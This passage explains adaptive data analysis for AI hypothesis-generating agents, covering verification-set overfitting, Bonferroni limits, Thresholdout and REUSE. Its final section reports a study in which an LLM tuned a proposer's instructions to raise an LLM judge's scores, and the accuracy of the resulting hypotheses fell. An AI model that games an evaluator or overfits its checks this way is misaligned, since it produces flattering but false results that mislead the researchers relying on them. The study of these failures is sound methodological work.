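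A session starts with a new hypothesis and continues for several rounds. After each round, the Generator receives the p-value, the effect size and advice on what to change. It also receives a summary of the dataset, a few sample texts and the hypotheses accepted in earlier sessions. HypAgent, the system in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), uses a similar loop to propose, screen and refine hypotheses on one dataset. It keeps a list of rejected claims to avoid retrying them.

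ExperiGen uses the same data in every round. With T rounds in a session, it accepts a hypothesis only if its p-value is below 0.05/T. This corrects for the number of rounds in a session but not for the number of sessions. Even if the Generator wrote every hypothesis in advance, up to 1.5 of every 30 sessions could accept a false hypothesis on average. The average could be higher because each hypothesis after the first depends on the results of earlier rounds.

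Sengupta and colleagues therefore also test the results on held-out data, using the same kind of regression as Movva and colleagues with a Bonferroni correction. Across ten datasets, 157 of ExperiGen's hypotheses passed, compared with 76 for HypotheSAEs and 37 for HypoGeniC. The paper's table doesn't give the number each system submitted, so we can't calculate survival rates from it like the 33% in the stroke trial.

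More detailed feedback helps the Generator. When the Generator learned only whether the system had accepted its hypothesis, the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 9 for news headlines and from 16 to 8 for hotel reviews.

Revision can also remove errors that a random split would miss. Like HypotheSAEs, ExperiGen found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicts Republican speakers in Congress, but its Generator then prompted a check of whether this depended on the session. The majority party used the phrase about 3.2 times as often as the minority, and about 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. The pattern reversed in a Congress with a Democratic majority. Held-out speeches from the original sessions would have confirmed the original pattern, because they have the same imbalance. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires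 Adversarial Experiments* that agents should mainly search for ways a claim can fail, as ExperiGen did here.

On the Congress speeches, Sengupta and colleagues count 22 valid hypotheses and 1 spurious one for ExperiGen, 15 valid and 3 spurious for HypotheSAEs, and 5 valid and 3 spurious for HypoGeniC. They report that data scientists rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's hypotheses in a manual review, compared with 20–25% for the earlier systems. One spurious hypothesis in 23 is compatible with a true spurious rate between about 1% and 21%.

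Five professors also gave 25 ratings of ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion. They called the hypothesis novel in 88% of the ratings and worth pursuing in 76% (the abstract gives 70%, which is not a whole number of ratings out of 25). They read ExperiGen's own statistics, so their ratings measure whether the hypotheses are interesting, not whether the hypotheses hold on new data.

A company tested one hypothesis on entirely new data. ExperiGen had found that website forms get more sign-ups when they are centred and have a soft shadow. The company showed a randomly chosen half of its visitors a page with this design, which produced 15,100 sign-ups, compared with 3,400 for the old page.

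### How a verification set stops being unseen

Suppose an agent has 100 reviews each of airlines A and B as a verification set. It tests 61 worthless properties, each of which applies to a random half of the reviews. After each test, the agent learns only whether the property was more common in A or in B.

The agent then combines the properties into a score. A review gets a point for each property it has that was more common in A, and a point for each property it lacks that was more common in B. The final hypothesis is that reviews of A more often score at least 31 of the 61 points.

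By chance, each property is slightly more common in one airline's reviews, and the agent now has data showing which one. A review's answer on a single property therefore matches its airline about 52.8% of the time instead of 50%. Over 61 properties these small advantages add up, so about 67% of A's reviews reach 31 points, compared with 33% of B's. The difference score is 0.34, with a p-value of about one in a million, but the expected score on new reviews is 0.

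A Bonferroni correction for the agent's 62 tests doesn't help here. It sets a threshold of 0.0008, which the final hypothesis easily meets. But the results of the first 61 tests could have come out in 2⁶¹ ways, each leading to a different final hypothesis. The agent tested only one of these hypotheses, and which one it tested depended on the verification data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this way of counting to correct the result. If all the earlier answers together fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ hypotheses the agent could test next. If each has a probability β of passing by chance, the probability that the chosen one does so is at most

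$$2^k \beta$$

With 61 bits, the threshold would have to be 0.05/2⁶¹, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and the final hypothesis does not meet it. A full p-value contains many more bits than a yes or no, so an agent that sees p-values can fit the verification set much faster.

Real agents combine earlier results, though not by adding up points like this. ExperiGen's Generator, for instance, derived a new hypothesis about persuasion from two that had already succeeded. VibeCheck's later rounds also depend on earlier results, because they use the prompts its classifier got wrong. In practice, reusing a benchmark often does less damage than the worst case allows.

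### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult the same verification set many times. The analyst can use the proposal set freely but can reach the verification set only through the algorithm. A question is a function φ that gives each sample a value between 0 and 1. Let E_P and E_V be its averages on the proposal and verification sets. The answer is

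$$a(\phi) = \begin{cases} E_P[\phi] & \text{if } |E_V[\phi] - E_P[\phi]| \le \hat{T} + \eta \\ E_V[\phi] + \xi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T̂ is a threshold with random noise added, and η and ξ are further random noise. If the two averages are close, the analyst gets the proposal-set average and learns only that it is close to the verification average. If they are far apart, the analyst gets the verification average with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, the algorithm stops answering.

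To use this for a difference score, an analyst can treat two reviews, one from each airline, as one sample. If φ is the pairwise score from the 2022 system, with ties counting as one half, its average is (1 + d)/2. With a threshold of 0.04 and a budget of 10, two questions might go like this:

| Hypothesis | Average, proposal set | Average, verification set | Threshold after noise | Answer | Budget left |
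|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "complains that the crew was dismissive" | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 10 |
| "mentions family" | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.50 (0.51 with noise) | 9 |

The analyst learns that the first difference seems real and that the second was an accident of the proposal set.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any single record. If no single review can change the answers much, an agent can't learn enough from the answers to fit its next hypothesis to chance patterns in the reviews.

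This protection needs a lot of data. If each set had 100 reviews of each airline, the two sets' averages for a worthless property that half the reviews have would differ by more than 0.04 about 40% of the time, and a budget of 10 would run out after about 24 hypotheses.

Suppose an analyst wants to use Thresholdout to test 60 hypotheses with a budget of 10, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth. The formal guarantee proved by Dwork and colleagues then requires about 13 million verification samples. If the 60 hypotheses were written in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would require only 389 samples in total. Even a new set of 389 for each hypothesis would take only about 23,000. By these bounds, Thresholdout needs less data than fresh sets only after about 30,000 hypotheses. It may work with much smaller sets in practice, because the constants in the proof are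 conservative, but then the guarantee doesn't apply.

For a report with a few dozen hypotheses, a final test set is therefore the better choice. The agent can see every p-value while it searches, and a Bonferroni correction needs to count only the hypotheses on the final list. But the analyst can open the set only once. Thresholdout can warn an agent during the search, which is useful when the search is very long and new data are unavailable.

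When new data are easy to collect, neither set has to be reused. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that fixes each candidate before collecting a new sample to test it. An analyst comparing two language models can do this by sending them new prompts, but an analyst with a fixed archive of reviews can't. The most adaptive method that Madras and colleagues compared bases its queries and hypotheses on everything the model has answered so far, which does no harm if the final test uses new queries.

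### Telling the agent only yes or no

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to agents that improve a program step by step. Its method, REUSE, tests every proposed change on the same evaluation set. The agent learns only which change, if any, the method accepted.

This keeps the number of possible histories small. Suppose the agent proposes one change per round and has had two accepted in the first nine rounds. Those two acceptances could have fallen in 36 different pairs of rounds, so there are 36 possible candidates for round ten, and the test must allow for all of them. In general, with K candidates per round and p earlier acceptances, REUSE gives each comparison in round t an error allowance of

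$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

With α = 0.05, the candidate in round ten gets an allowance of about one in a million. The allowances for all possible histories add up to at most 5%.

Sun and colleagues tried this on a program that classifies forest types. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight changes per round, all tested on the same 2,000 examples. They then used 50,000 other examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

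| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted in 30 runs (approx.) | False | Final improvement, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, no correction | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Bonferroni | 39 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 96 | 0 | 7.02 |

The Bonferroni rule also made no false acceptances, so this experiment doesn't show that an agent's use of earlier results can make a Bonferroni correction fail in practice. Without a correction, about 19% of the accepted changes were false, but they did little harm to the final program, which improved as much as it did with REUSE. False acceptances matter more in a list of differences between datasets, because each one puts a false statement in the report.

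REUSE restricts only what the agent learns from the evaluation set, and the agent can still study separate development data in full. ExperiGen could similarly provide p-values and advice from the proposal set but only a yes or no from the verification set. This might keep much of the benefit of feedback, but Sengupta and colleagues did not test it, because their experiment removed the detailed feedback altogether.

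### Tuning a proposer to please a judge

An agent can also learn to exploit the model that scores its hypotheses. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, studied this with hypotheses they could check exactly. They used NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, two tables that record how well machine-learning models perform under every combination of certain design choices. A typical hypothesis is that one change to a network helps more when another part has a particular setting. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true.

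Claude Opus repeatedly rewrote the proposer's instructions and procedure to raise the score from a judge, also Claude Opus. The judge rated novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10. Yang and Shi then compared the tuned proposer with a simple request for ten hypotheses, using 24 new runs of each.

| Benchmark | Proposer | Judge's score, simple → tuned | True hypotheses, simple → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
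| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet | not scored | 79% → 43% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus | 8.25 → 8.88 | 87% → 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.04 → 8.63 | 69% → 26% |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet | 8.12 → 9.17 | 82% → 43% |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus | 8.17 → 9.96 | 90% → 42% |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 → 8.63 | 89% → 35% |

The judge's scores rose in every comparison that included them, while the share of true hypotheses (the precision) fell by 46–68%. One reason is that the tuned instructions banned two kinds of hypothesis "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true. This explains only part of the drop, because on HPOBench the tuned proposer's hypotheses were also true less often than others of the same kind.

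New runs could not reveal this problem while the same judge scored them, as with the proposer that D5 trained on its verifier's scores. The judge still scored the tuned hypotheses higher with other proposers and on a benchmark not used in the tuning. A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, scored them higher for novelty but lower for quality, so their total score hardly changed. Only the check against the tables showed how much the tuning had reduced the hypotheses' accuracy.

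The result comes from one tuned set of instructions, and the judge rated novelty and quality, not truth. It therefore applies most directly to systems that rank hypotheses by a model's ratings of how interesting they are. Tuning does not always have this effect. When Yang and Shi tuned a proposer to produce true hypotheses that other models rated as unlikely, precision rose slightly in new runs, from 79% to 83%.

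Yang and Shi's first measure of such surprising hypotheses gave no credit to true hypotheses that predicted a lower effect, although these made up more than half of all the true ones. This fault came from how they had asked the other models for probabilities. Under this measure, Claude proposers seemed to do better in several comparisons when they could first read the results of cheap experiments, and three pre-registered stages with new runs supported the finding. When Yang and Shi corrected the measure and rescored the same runs, the benefit disappeared in three of the four comparisons and was inconclusive in the fourth.
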